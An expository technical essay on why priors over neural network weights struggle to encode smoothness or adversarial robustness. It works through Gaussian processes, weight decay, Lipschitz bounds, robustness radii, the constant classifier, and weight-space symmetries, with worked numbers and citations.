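# Why priors over neural network weights struggle to encode smoothness or robustness

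## Priors on weights and the functions they induce

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights are random variables. Before seeing any data, the modeller picks a probability distribution over the weights (the prior). Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution (the posterior). The network makes predictions by averaging over the posterior instead of using a single trained set of weights. This approach is attractive because it also provides a measure of the model's uncertainty.

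A prior over weights is hard to choose because people's beliefs are about how outputs should respond to inputs, such as that altering a few pixels should not make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But they have to specify a distribution over a modern network's millions or billions of weights, and no single weight means much by itself. Neal (1994) wrote in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* that a prior over network parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge".

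### From a weight prior to a function prior

Write the network as a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of all its weights. With one hidden layer, the formula is

f(x; w) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼ·x)

In a neural network with one hidden layer, hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights uⱼ and offset aⱼ, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function h such as tanh. The output is the sum of the results, with weights vⱼ and an offset b. Neal's lecture on this architecture, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (2012), gives the weights independent normal priors, with a separate spread for each group of weights. The usual default is the cruder isotropic Gaussian prior, under which every weight is an independent normal variable with mean zero and the same variance s². Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural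 Networks*, find no theoretical reason to prefer a Gaussian and attribute its popularity to its well-studied mathematics.

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training data D. For regression with Gaussian noise, its negative logarithm is the familiar squared error, up to constants; for classification it is the cross-entropy loss. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

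p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

and the prediction for a new input x* is an average over it:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

Replacing p(w | D) with p(w) in the integral gives the model's predictions before it has seen any data. A common shortcut is to skip the integral and use only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the weight setting with the highest posterior density.

Each draw of the weights w from the prior defines a function f(·; w), and the distribution of these functions is the function prior. For any inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the function prior determines how the outputs f(x₁; w), …, f(xₙ; w) vary together from one draw to the next. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) point out in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the architecture shapes this distribution as much as the weight prior does, and that the nonlinearity makes their combined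 effect hard to characterise or control.

The function prior matters more than the weight prior because the likelihood depends on w only through the outputs of f. Two weight priors that induce the same function prior therefore give identical posterior predictions on every dataset, however different they are as distributions over weights. Wilson (2026), in *Gaussian Processes*, describes parameters in isolation as "completely divorced from the statistical properties of a model".

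### Where the translation is exact

In one family of models, a belief about functions translates into a belief about weights with nothing lost. Take linear regression, f(x) = w·x, with w drawn from N(0, s²I). For any two inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |w·(x − x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x − x′‖

with equality when the move from x to x′ points along w. The weight vector is the slope of the function, and its length ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Under the prior, the change f(x) − f(x′) is normal with standard deviation s‖x − x′‖. Suppose someone believes that moving the input by 0.1 in some given direction should change the output by less than 0.05, with 95% probability. Then 1.96 × 0.1 × s = 0.05, so s is about 0.26. The belief has become a number.

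In a linear model with many inputs, ‖w‖ concentrates near s√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d is 784, and the s just computed implies a Lipschitz constant of about 7.1, with nearly all draws between 6.8 and 7.5. A move of 0.1 in the worst direction then changes the output by about 0.7, not 0.05. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, notes more generally that a standard Gaussian in many dimensions puts its mass on a thin spherical shell, so it is far from uninformative. In the linear model, at least, the shell's radius is the Lipschitz constant, so one can choose s to give the desired value.

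Rasmussen and Williams (2006) work through the rest of the linear case in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The posterior is again Gaussian, and its peak, the MAP estimate, is the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares plus the penalty ‖w‖²/(2s²). Their example fits a line to three data points. The data determine the slope much more precisely than the intercept, so the prior pulls the intercept towards zero and leaves the slope almost unchanged.

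Straight lines are a poor model of most things, so the next step is to replace x by a list of fixed features φ(x), for example the powers 1, x, x², and to write f(x) = w·φ(x). The function now bends, but it is still linear in the weights. If w comes from N(0, Σ), then the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x′)

A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, or GP, and k is its kernel. One can also start from the other end, choosing k directly and never mentioning weights. The kernel most people try first is the squared exponential,

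k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

It has two parameters, and both have a plain meaning. The amplitude σ is the standard deviation of the output at any one input. The lengthscale ℓ says how far the input has to move before the output can change substantially. A move of a tenth of a lengthscale typically changes the output by about a tenth of the amplitude; after three lengthscales the two outputs are almost unrelated. In one dimension, a random function from this prior crosses zero going upwards 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of input on average. That is once every 6.3 units for ℓ = 1, once every 1.9 units for ℓ = 0.3 and once every 19 units for ℓ = 3. The typical slope is σ/ℓ, which plays the part that s played in the linear model. (Conventions vary. Tran and colleagues leave out the factor 2 in the exponent, so their lengthscale is √2 times this one.)

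The kernel and its lengthscale visibly affect a GP's predictions. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generate data from a GP with ℓ = 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fit the same points with two wrong lengthscales, re-tuning the other parameters each time. With ℓ = 0.3, the estimated noise drops to 0.00005, and the model fits a chance difference between two neighbouring points as a sharp swing in the function. With ℓ = 3, the estimated noise rises to 0.89, and the model treats nearly all the variation in the data as noise around a slowly varying curve. Far from the data, the error bars widen until they match the prior amplitude. In *The Kernel Cookbook*, Duvenaud attributes almost all of a GP's generalisation behaviour to the choice of kernel.

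Rasmussen and Williams construct a random function by summing bell-shaped bumps of width ℓ, placed densely along the input axis, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian weight with the same variance. In the limit of infinitely many bumps, the result is a GP with a squared-exponential kernel whose lengthscale is √2ℓ. The weight prior is an isotropic Gaussian, and its variance sets only the amplitude of the functions. Their smoothness depends entirely on the features, here the bumps. If the bumps were ten times narrower, the functions would be ten times as wiggly under the same weight prior.

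### What a hidden layer changes

In a neural network, the features also depend on weights. If the hidden weights aⱼ and uⱼ are fixed, the one-hidden-layer network is a linear model with features h(aⱼ + uⱼ·x), and Gaussian output weights give a GP with a known kernel, as above. But the hidden weights are also drawn from the prior, and each draw gives different features and therefore a different kernel. The function prior is thus a mixture of many GPs, some smooth and some jagged. Rasmussen and Williams warn that such adaptive features are "much harder to treat", except with infinitely many hidden units, where the function prior can become a GP again.

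The isotropic prior also can't control the sharpness and height of a function's features separately. Large hidden weights make features sharp and large output weights make them tall, but a single parameter, s, sets the scale of both groups of weights. A GP has a separate control for each property. Neal restores some of this control by giving each group of weights its own variance. Fortuin mentions that networks built from bump-shaped units allow fuller control, because a modeller can encode lengthscale and amplitude directly in the weight prior.

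To see exactly which step of the translation fails, it helps to remove the nonlinearity altogether. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study a network with one input, M hidden units and no nonlinear function:

f(x; w) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M) x

Like linear regression with a single weight, this network can represent only straight lines through the origin. But its slope β is now a sum of products of weights, so the weight vector is no longer the slope and its length is no longer the Lipschitz constant. With one hidden unit, the weights (1, 2) and (10, 0.2) both give slope 2, though the second vector is more than four times as long.

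The parameter s also affects the slope differently in the network. In linear regression with one input, halving s halves the typical slope. In the network, the slope has standard deviation s²√M, so halving s divides the typical slope by four, and widening the network makes it steeper even if the prior on each weight stays the same. The penalty on a slope also has a different shape. In linear regression, a slope of β has a penalty of β²/(2s²). In the network, the most probable weights that produce slope β have input and output weights of equal size in each unit, and their penalty is |β|/s². With s = 1, a slope of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.005 in the linear model and 0.1 in the network, while a slope of 10 has a penalty of 50 in the linear model and 10 in the network. At the most probable weights for each slope, the same Gaussian prior therefore penalizes gentle slopes more and steep slopes less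 in the network than in the linear model.

When h is nonlinear, the network's slope at x is Σⱼ vⱼ uⱼ h′(aⱼ + uⱼ·x), where h′ is the derivative of h. The slope therefore varies with x and depends on every weight in the network.

### Weight decay and ordinary training

Few people train Bayesian neural networks, but Gaussian priors on weights also matter in ordinary training because they correspond to weight decay. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, the log-posterior is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood minus ‖w‖²/(2s²). The MAP estimate therefore minimises the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Each step of plain gradient descent on this objective, with learning rate η, multiplies the weights by (1 − η/s²) before applying the gradient of the loss. This is weight decay, one of the oldest regularisers. *Scale Weight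 Decay and Train Better* (2026) traces it to Krogh and Hertz and cites Inkling, a frontier-scale model from Thinking Machines Lab, as a recent case of its use. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a decay coefficient of 0.1 has become a kind of default in language-model pretraining.

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explains that the penalty and the decay step coincide for plain stochastic gradient descent but differ for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each weight. With such an optimiser, we cannot convert a coefficient of 0.1 into a prior variance by solving for s. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that nearly every large model has an isotropic Gaussian prior, although *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) states the equivalence without qualification.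 A MAP estimate also leaves out the averaging that makes a method Bayesian, as Arbel and colleagues stress. Weight decay still favours small weights under both kinds of optimiser, so the question of how it affects the function remains.

For safety, the prior matters most on inputs where the training data do not determine the model's output. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* argues that for language models, the data determine the posterior in only a small subspace of the weights, and the prior determines the rest. Changing the weights in some of the remaining directions does not affect the function, but changing them in others may alter what the model does on unfamiliar inputs, where no training example would have revealed the problem. Trained networks also tend to be overconfident on such inputs, which *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural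 Networks* (2025) gives as a reason for using Bayesian methods. If the prior does not reflect beliefs that anyone holds about these inputs, the resulting uncertainty estimates deserve little trust.

### Three claims about weight priors

Much of the argument over these priors comes down to three claims.

One reason weight priors struggle to encode smoothness or robustness is that the map from weights to functions is opaque. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, call the usual prior "rarely meaningful". *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, describes formulating a good prior on the weights as "virtually impossible". Anyone can draw weights from a prior and plot the resulting functions, but it is hard to find a prior over weights that produces a desired distribution over functions.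 However, Kobialka and colleagues advocate the isotropic Gaussian prior, and Fortuin records a long-standing view that it is good enough, provided the architecture encodes the modeller's assumptions.

Another claim is that shrinking the weights leads to constant functions. This is true at the extreme, since setting every weight in the one-hidden-layer formula to zero, apart from the offset b, gives f(x; w) = b for every input. Arbel and colleagues report a result by Blaas and Roberts that the Lipschitz constant of a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian priors rises with the prior variance, from which they infer that a lower variance should give more robustness. By that reasoning, the most robust network has zero prior variance and ignores its input. Whether there is a useful range of variances above zero depends on how quickly accuracy drops as the variance falls.

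The most hopeful claim is that priors over functions can be converted into priors over weights. Tran and colleagues choose a GP and tune the weight prior until the functions it induces come close to that GP. Alberts and Bilionis construct a weight prior directly from a kernel, while *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) describes a method that also learns the nonlinear function h. If such conversions work at scale, the opacity of weight priors matters much less in practice, because the modeller can state a lengthscale and let an algorithm find the weight prior. The modeller still has to choose which GP to aim for, and Tran and colleagues concede that imposing a GP prior on a network is "essentially heuristic", with no theory to show that it must be better.

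## Smoothness, robustness and the constant classifier

Smoothness in a neural network can mean any of several properties, and a prior that encodes one may not encode the others.

### Kinds of smoothness

Differentiability is the weakest of these properties. A differentiable function has a slope at every input, but that slope can be arbitrarily large. For example, tanh(1000x) is differentiable everywhere, but it climbs from almost −1 to almost 1 as x goes from −0.005 to 0.005. In contrast, |x| isn't differentiable at zero, where it has a corner, but its output never changes faster than its input.

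The Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change, does limit the slope:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function, L equals the greatest length of the gradient, a fact that the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives in its general form. So tanh(1000x) has L = 1000, and |x| has L = 1. A local Lipschitz constant covers only the pairs inside some region, usually a small ball around one input, and it can be far smaller than the global one. Beyond x = 0.01, for example, tanh(1000x) is practically flat.

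Neither the global nor the local Lipschitz constant is easy to compute for a neural network. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the global constant exactly is NP-hard, so people usually multiply the constants of the separate layers to get an upper bound. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), global bounds are typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour, while the exact local constant is tighter but also intractable. Some networks have no finite global constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer's slope is unbounded because its attention layers multiply the input by weights that themselves depend on the input.

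The lengthscale of a GP describes how steep its draws typically are, but doesn't limit how steep they can get. With σ and ℓ both 1, the typical slope is 1, but the slope rises past 3 about once every 330 units of input, and on a long enough line it will exceed any limit. So although a draw from this GP is infinitely differentiable, it has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole line.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately perturbed slightly to change the label a classifier gives it. The adversarial robustness of a classifier at an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label there. This doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, and Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be confidently wrong throughout a neighbourhood. They therefore measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and would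 still classify correctly after any perturbation of size up to ε.

A classifier's label jumps at the boundary between classes, so the label has no useful Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the simplest case, in which two training points belong to opposite classes and the classifier switches halfway between them. The slope at the switch is infinite, yet either point can move almost half the distance to the other before its label changes. To connect slopes with robustness, we have to look at the score that determines the label.

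### The robustness radius

Suppose a binary classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts "plus" when f(x) > 0 and "minus" when f(x) < 0. If the network has a separate score for each class, f is the difference between the two scores, and |f(x)| is the margin.

Now suppose x′ gets a different label from x. Then f(x) and f(x′) lie on opposite sides of zero, so they differ by at least |f(x)|. They also differ by at most L‖x − x′‖. Putting the two together,

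‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)| / L

No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/L can change the label. For example, if the score is 0.6 and L = 2, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.3. A local Lipschitz constant gives the same guarantee for perturbations that stay inside the region where it holds. For more than two classes and Euclidean distances, Brau and colleagues give the safe radius as the margin divided by √2·L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores.

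They compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on the image, and a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to bring it to zero. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only about 0.34, thirty times smaller, but its guaranteed radius was about 0.24, more than three times the size of that perturbation.

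A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives a formal version of this claim, which is that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small training loss at a point and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant there.

### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

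A small L is no better evidence. Multiplying f by a positive number c keeps the sign of every score, so no label changes. The margin becomes c|f(x)| and the Lipschitz constant becomes cL, so c cancels in the radius. With c = 0.01, the score of 0.6 falls to 0.006 and L falls from 2 to 0.02, but the radius is still 0.3. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score uninformative.

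*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing the score of any network with a finite L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function (one with L at most 1) with the same accuracy and the same weaknesses. Capping L does not even prevent a network from memorising noise. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy.

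In the one-hidden-layer network, multiplying the output weights vⱼ and the offset b by 0.01 is enough to rescale the function. An isotropic Gaussian prior gives the smaller weights a higher density, although the classifier is exactly as robust as before. In a GP, rescaling changes only the amplitude σ, and where a draw changes sign depends only on ℓ.

Scale does matter once a loss is involved. Cross-entropy converts the score f to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0.6 means 65% and a score of 0.006 means barely more than 50%. Training on this loss keeps rewarding larger scores, however large they already are. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving the loss to zero on the training set makes L grow without limit. In their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about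 99%.

If L is kept small during training, the network can't scale up all its scores at once, so the limit affects which boundaries it learns. Chiron and colleagues show that this differs from rescaling the scores after training. For a trained 1-Lipschitz network, they found that multiplying the scores by about 1.85 made its predicted probabilities match its accuracy. When they instead trained separate networks with different limits, the best match came at L ≈ 32, because the looser limit had produced a much more accurate network.

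### The constant classifier

If f(x) = b for every x, with b not zero, then L = 0 and no perturbation, however large, changes the label. The accuracy of this constant classifier is the share of the data that belongs to the class it predicts. That is 10% for ten equally common classes, and 99% for a fraud detector that always answers "not fraud" when one transaction in a hundred is fraudulent. Its robust accuracy is the same at every ε. On balanced data, this accuracy is low enough to show that the classifier is poor, but on the fraud data other classifiers may have trouble exceeding 99%.

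Shrinking a network's scores does not always make the classifier constant. If the output weights and the offset shrink by the same factor, the labels stay the same until the scores reach zero. If only the output weights shrink and the offset is nonzero, the labels eventually all become the same. Suppose f(x) = c g(x) + b, where g ranges from −5 to 5 over the data and b = 0.1. Once c drops below 0.02, the first term can no longer outweigh the offset, and every input gets the same label. Whether a tight weight prior pushes a trained network this far is an empirical question.

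A robustness measure can avoid rewarding constant classifiers by penalizing errors. Béthune and colleagues define such a measure for 1-Lipschitz scores, where |f(x)| is a guaranteed robustness radius. They average this radius over the data, with a plus sign where the label is right and a minus sign where it is wrong. On a single class, a constant classifier can score arbitrarily high. When both classes count equally, an offset b adds as much on one class as it subtracts on the other, so a constant classifier totals zero. The best achievable total is the Wasserstein distance between the two classes, which is the smallest average distance the inputs of one class must move to turn into the inputs of the other. This distance is positive whenever the classes differ.

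The constant classifier therefore doesn't get the highest score on this measure, but a classifier that does may be nearly as useless. The same paper proves that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every classifier that maximises the measure is wrong almost half the time. A prior that rewarded average radius, even with errors counted negatively, would still need something else to ensure accuracy.

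### Nearby classes need a steep score

There is also a limit on how small L can be if the classifier is to be any use. Suppose x and x′ are a distance r apart and have opposite labels, and the network classifies both correctly with scores of at least m in size. Then f(x) ≥ m and f(x′) ≤ −m, so the scores differ by at least 2m. They can differ by at most Lr. Therefore

L ≥ 2m / r

With r = 0.5 and m = 1, L must be at least 4. At L = 4, each point has a guaranteed radius of 1/4, which is half the distance between them. Raising the scores does not increase this radius, because L must rise in proportion.

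If L is fixed, the bound limits the network's confidence. For L = 1 and r = 0.5, the scores can't both exceed 0.25, so the network can't give both points a probability above 56%. Giving both 95% requires scores of 2.94 and an L of at least 11.8, and giving both 99% requires an L of at least 18.4. Chiron and colleagues describe the same effect for whole datasets. Where the true label probabilities change sharply over a short distance, a network whose L is too low has to smooth out the change and is underconfident as a result.

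The global Lipschitz constant L depends on the closest pair of points with opposite labels. If a single such pair, possibly mislabelled, lies 0.01 apart, scores of ±1 require L ≥ 200, even if every other pair is one unit apart and needs only L ≥ 2.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Under the bound, a classifier has to give up some accuracy or some robustness if the classes overlap or nearly touch, but it might have both if they are well apart.

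*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case of the first kind. The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d further features is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is about 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so each of these features alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. If an adversary shifts each of them by 2η = 0.06 toward the wrong label, the average is right less than 1% of the time.

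Their theorem shows that any classifier on this data with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data does not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. The robust choice here is the classifier that uses only the first feature, rather than the constant classifier, which would score 50%. The first-feature classifier gets 95% on both measures, so robustness lowers standard accuracy by about five points.

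*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class in four real image datasets. Distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The other two are calculated from the second column, and the last uses the 2m/r bound with m = 1.

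| Dataset | Usual perturbation size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Least L for scores of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 9.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 21 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 11 |

In every row, half the distance is larger than the usual perturbation, but only by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN. The SVHN figure excludes three duplicated or very noisy images out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning.

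When the classes are at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues can write down a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r:

f(x) = [dist(x, minus class) − dist(x, plus class)] / 2r

On any input from the plus class, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. By the same argument, the score is at most −1 on any input from the minus class. Each distance changes no faster than x does, so L is at most 2/(2r) = 1/r, which is the minimum that the 2m/r bound allows for scores of ±1 at distance 2r. The trade-off therefore disappears on such data. Yang and colleagues note that Tsipras's example falls outside their result only because its Gaussian features have unlimited range and its first feature is noisy, so the classes overlap.

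This shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The formula needs the distance to every possible image of a class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In the same paper, an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 had 93.8% test accuracy and 0% under attack. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in output under small perturbations, raised accuracy under attack to 48.6% at its strongest setting, but test accuracy fell to 84.5%. Its accuracy under attack was 43 points higher on training images than on test images, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the problem lies in generalisation. More recently, Brau and colleagues report a best robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, without guarantees, from a model trained on 300 million generated images.

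Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that one can be learned from a sample. For any sample size, they construct a family of distributions. For every distribution in the family, a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple linear rule learned from the sample is 100% accurate. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family, because the sample doesn't contain the information needed to learn a robust classifier. This is an artificial worst case, but it is where a good prior would help most, since the missing information has to come from outside the sample.

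Limited expressiveness is a poor explanation for the trade-off. Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz score can reproduce any binary classifier on a bounded set of inputs, provided that each class occupies a closed region. This again assumes that the classes are separate, because two such regions with no point in common are always some distance apart. The signed distance to the boundary is one such score, and its guaranteed radius |f(x)| equals the true radius. They blame the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks on the default scale of the cross-entropy loss. After tuning that scale, they got 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a small network.

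### How many parameters smoothness takes

Network size may matter too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training points with d-dimensional inputs and a class of functions with p parameters. If a function in the class has training error below the noise level of the labels, its Lipschitz constant L is, with high probability, at least of order √(nd/p). With as many parameters as data points, L is at least of order √d, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. Reducing L to a constant requires about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the data alone.

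The argument is short for random labels of ±1. In many dimensions, the values of a function with Lipschitz constant L cluster tightly around their mean, so the function can't often be near +1 and also often near −1. At least one of these events has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function therefore matches all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match every label.

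The proof assumes this clustering, called isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere. It also assumes noisy labels, parameters of moderate size, and a function that changes smoothly as its parameters change. The theorem is about regression, and it does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke call their application of the theorem to real data highly speculative. Using an effective dimension between 15 and 150 for MNIST, they predict that robust networks need 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, whereas earlier experiments had found robust networks with 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet they predict 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, more than any robustly trained network had at the time.

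The MNIST results of Yang and colleagues fit the general idea. Increasing the TRADES penalty made a small network smoother but less robust to attack. Its measured local Lipschitz constant fell from 9.7 to 2.9, while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack from 96.6% to 93.7%. On a larger network, the same change lowered the constant from 4.7 to 1.4 without reducing either accuracy.

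*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) relaxes the earlier assumptions to allow any distribution on a bounded space, and proves weaker lower bounds on L, of order √(n/p) and n^(1/d). The second bound holds for models of any size but is weak in high dimensions. For MNIST's 60,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.01 with d = 784 and only 3 with d = 10. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to loss under adversarial attack and finds the same n^(1/d) rate. It also shows that a smooth function that has fitted noise does well under small attacks on its training points but worse under attacks on new points, so a low L alone does not ensure that robustness generalizes.

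For classifiers, von Berg and colleagues replace L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling does not change. Under isoperimetry and label noise, they again find that a classifier that fits the noise needs about nd parameters to keep this distance large. The constant classifier has no boundary, so its average distance is infinite, and only the requirement to fit the data excludes it.

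### Is the Lipschitz constant the wrong measure?

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, think it is. They cite work on large models that fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. Such a model can be split into a smooth part, which makes the good predictions, and narrow spikes, which fit the noisy training points. The spikes give the model a very large Lipschitz constant L, so minimising L may be the wrong aim.

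This is a good objection to the global constant, since a spike one millionth of a unit wide can raise L into the millions and leave almost every input unaffected. The objection is less convincing against local measures. If a spike flips the label within ε of an image that matters, an attacker can use it however narrow it is, and the local constant around that image will reflect it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares local Lipschitz bounds with the failure rates of two networks under attacks of eight sizes, and the two measures are consistent. The sample is small, but Yang and colleagues also found that, across their training methods, lower local constants mostly went with higher accuracy under attack, with diminishing returns. The relevant quantity is the local constant relative to the margin.

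### What to ask of a prior

A useful prior should favour functions whose score changes little within the perturbation radius of realistic inputs. It should allow the score to change quickly in the gaps between classes, and it should not favour a function for being constant.

A GP with a well-chosen lengthscale ℓ comes fairly close to favouring robust classifiers without favouring constant ones. Suppose the gap between classes is seven times the size of a perturbation in the kernel's distance, roughly the ratio for CIFAR-10 in the table, and ℓ equals that gap. Under this prior, a perturbation has a 4.5% chance of changing the sign of the score, and two inputs separated by the gap have a 29% chance of getting different signs. Ten inputs spaced at least three lengthscales apart have about a 0.2% chance of all getting the same label, so the prior hardly favours constant classifiers. If ℓ is a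 hundred times larger, the chance of different signs across the gap drops to 0.3%, and the prior strongly favours a constant classifier.

Even this GP treats the region around a photograph and the empty space between photographs alike, because its kernel depends only on distance. A prior that distinguishes them needs information about where realistic inputs lie. An isotropic Gaussian prior on the weights gives less control over where the score is flat, since lowering s flattens it between the classes as well as near the data.

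## Why a density on weights does not rank functions

A prior density on weights does not rank functions by probability, because it assigns density to individual weight settings. Many settings compute the same function, and the map from weights to functions stretches some regions of weight space and squeezes others. For example, an isotropic Gaussian prior has its highest density where every weight is zero, and a network with zero weights computes a constant function. It does not follow that constant functions are the most probable under this prior, or that steep functions are improbable in proportion to the size of their weights.

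### Many settings, one function

Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, only reorders the terms in the sum Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼ·x). A network with ten hidden units therefore has 10!, or about 3.6 million, weight settings for nearly every function it can compute.

Infinitely many more weight vectors give the same function if h is the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Since h(cz) = c h(z) for any positive c, we can multiply uⱼ and aⱼ by c and divide vⱼ by c without changing the function. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that weight decay treats this rescaling differently from permuting the units, because only rescaling changes ‖w‖². For a hidden unit with one input and no offset, a standard normal prior gives the weights (u, v) = (1, 1) about 2 × 10²¹ times the density of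 the equivalent weights (10, 0.1).

Neither density is the probability of the function. To find the probability that a draw lands in some set A of functions, such as those with a slope below 0.1, we have to add up the density over every setting that gives a function in A:

P(f ∈ A) = ∫ p(w) dw, over all w with f(·; w) in A

A large region of low density can contribute more to this integral than a small region of high density. The thin shell that holds nearly all the draws in the linear model is one such large, low-density region.

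Training with weight decay does not necessarily find the most probable of the equivalent settings. Laurent and colleagues prove that, for any given ReLU network, exactly one rescaling minimises the squared length of the weights (leaving out the offsets). They then trained many copies of a 392-parameter network with weight decay, computed this minimum for each, and found that none had reached it. So even after training, the density at the final weights does not depend on the function alone.

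Another option is to remove the symmetries. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) describes a proposal by Pourzanjani and colleagues to sort the hidden units by their offsets, which removes permutations, and to fix the length of each unit's weight vector at one, which removes rescaling. Kurle and colleagues objected that sorting achieves little when the offsets are all close to zero. Sorting also leaves the function prior unchanged, because all the orderings had the same density and computed the same function. Fixing the lengths does change the function prior, but the modeller still has to find out what the new one is.

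### The two-weight network

The smallest network with this problem is f(x) = w₂w₁x, with both weights standard normal. Every setting on the curve w₂ = β/w₁ gives the slope β. Adding up the density along the curve gives

p(β) = ∫ φ(w₁) φ(β/w₁) dw₁/|w₁| = K₀(|β|)/π

where φ is the standard normal density and K₀ is a modified Bessel function. The factor 1/|w₁| is there because, when w₁ is small, a wide range of values of w₂ gives nearly the same slope. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal random variables*, collects the properties of this distribution. Its density grows without limit as β approaches zero, in proportion to −log|β|, and its tails fall off roughly exponentially, which is much slower than a normal distribution's. The variance is 1, the same as for a single standard normal weight, so the two are easy to compare:

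| Size of the slope | Product of two weights | Single weight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Below 0.1 | 22% | 8% |
| Above 3 | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The product gives more nearly flat functions and also more steep ones. (The infinite density at zero doesn't mean that draws are ever exactly flat. The probability of that is zero.)

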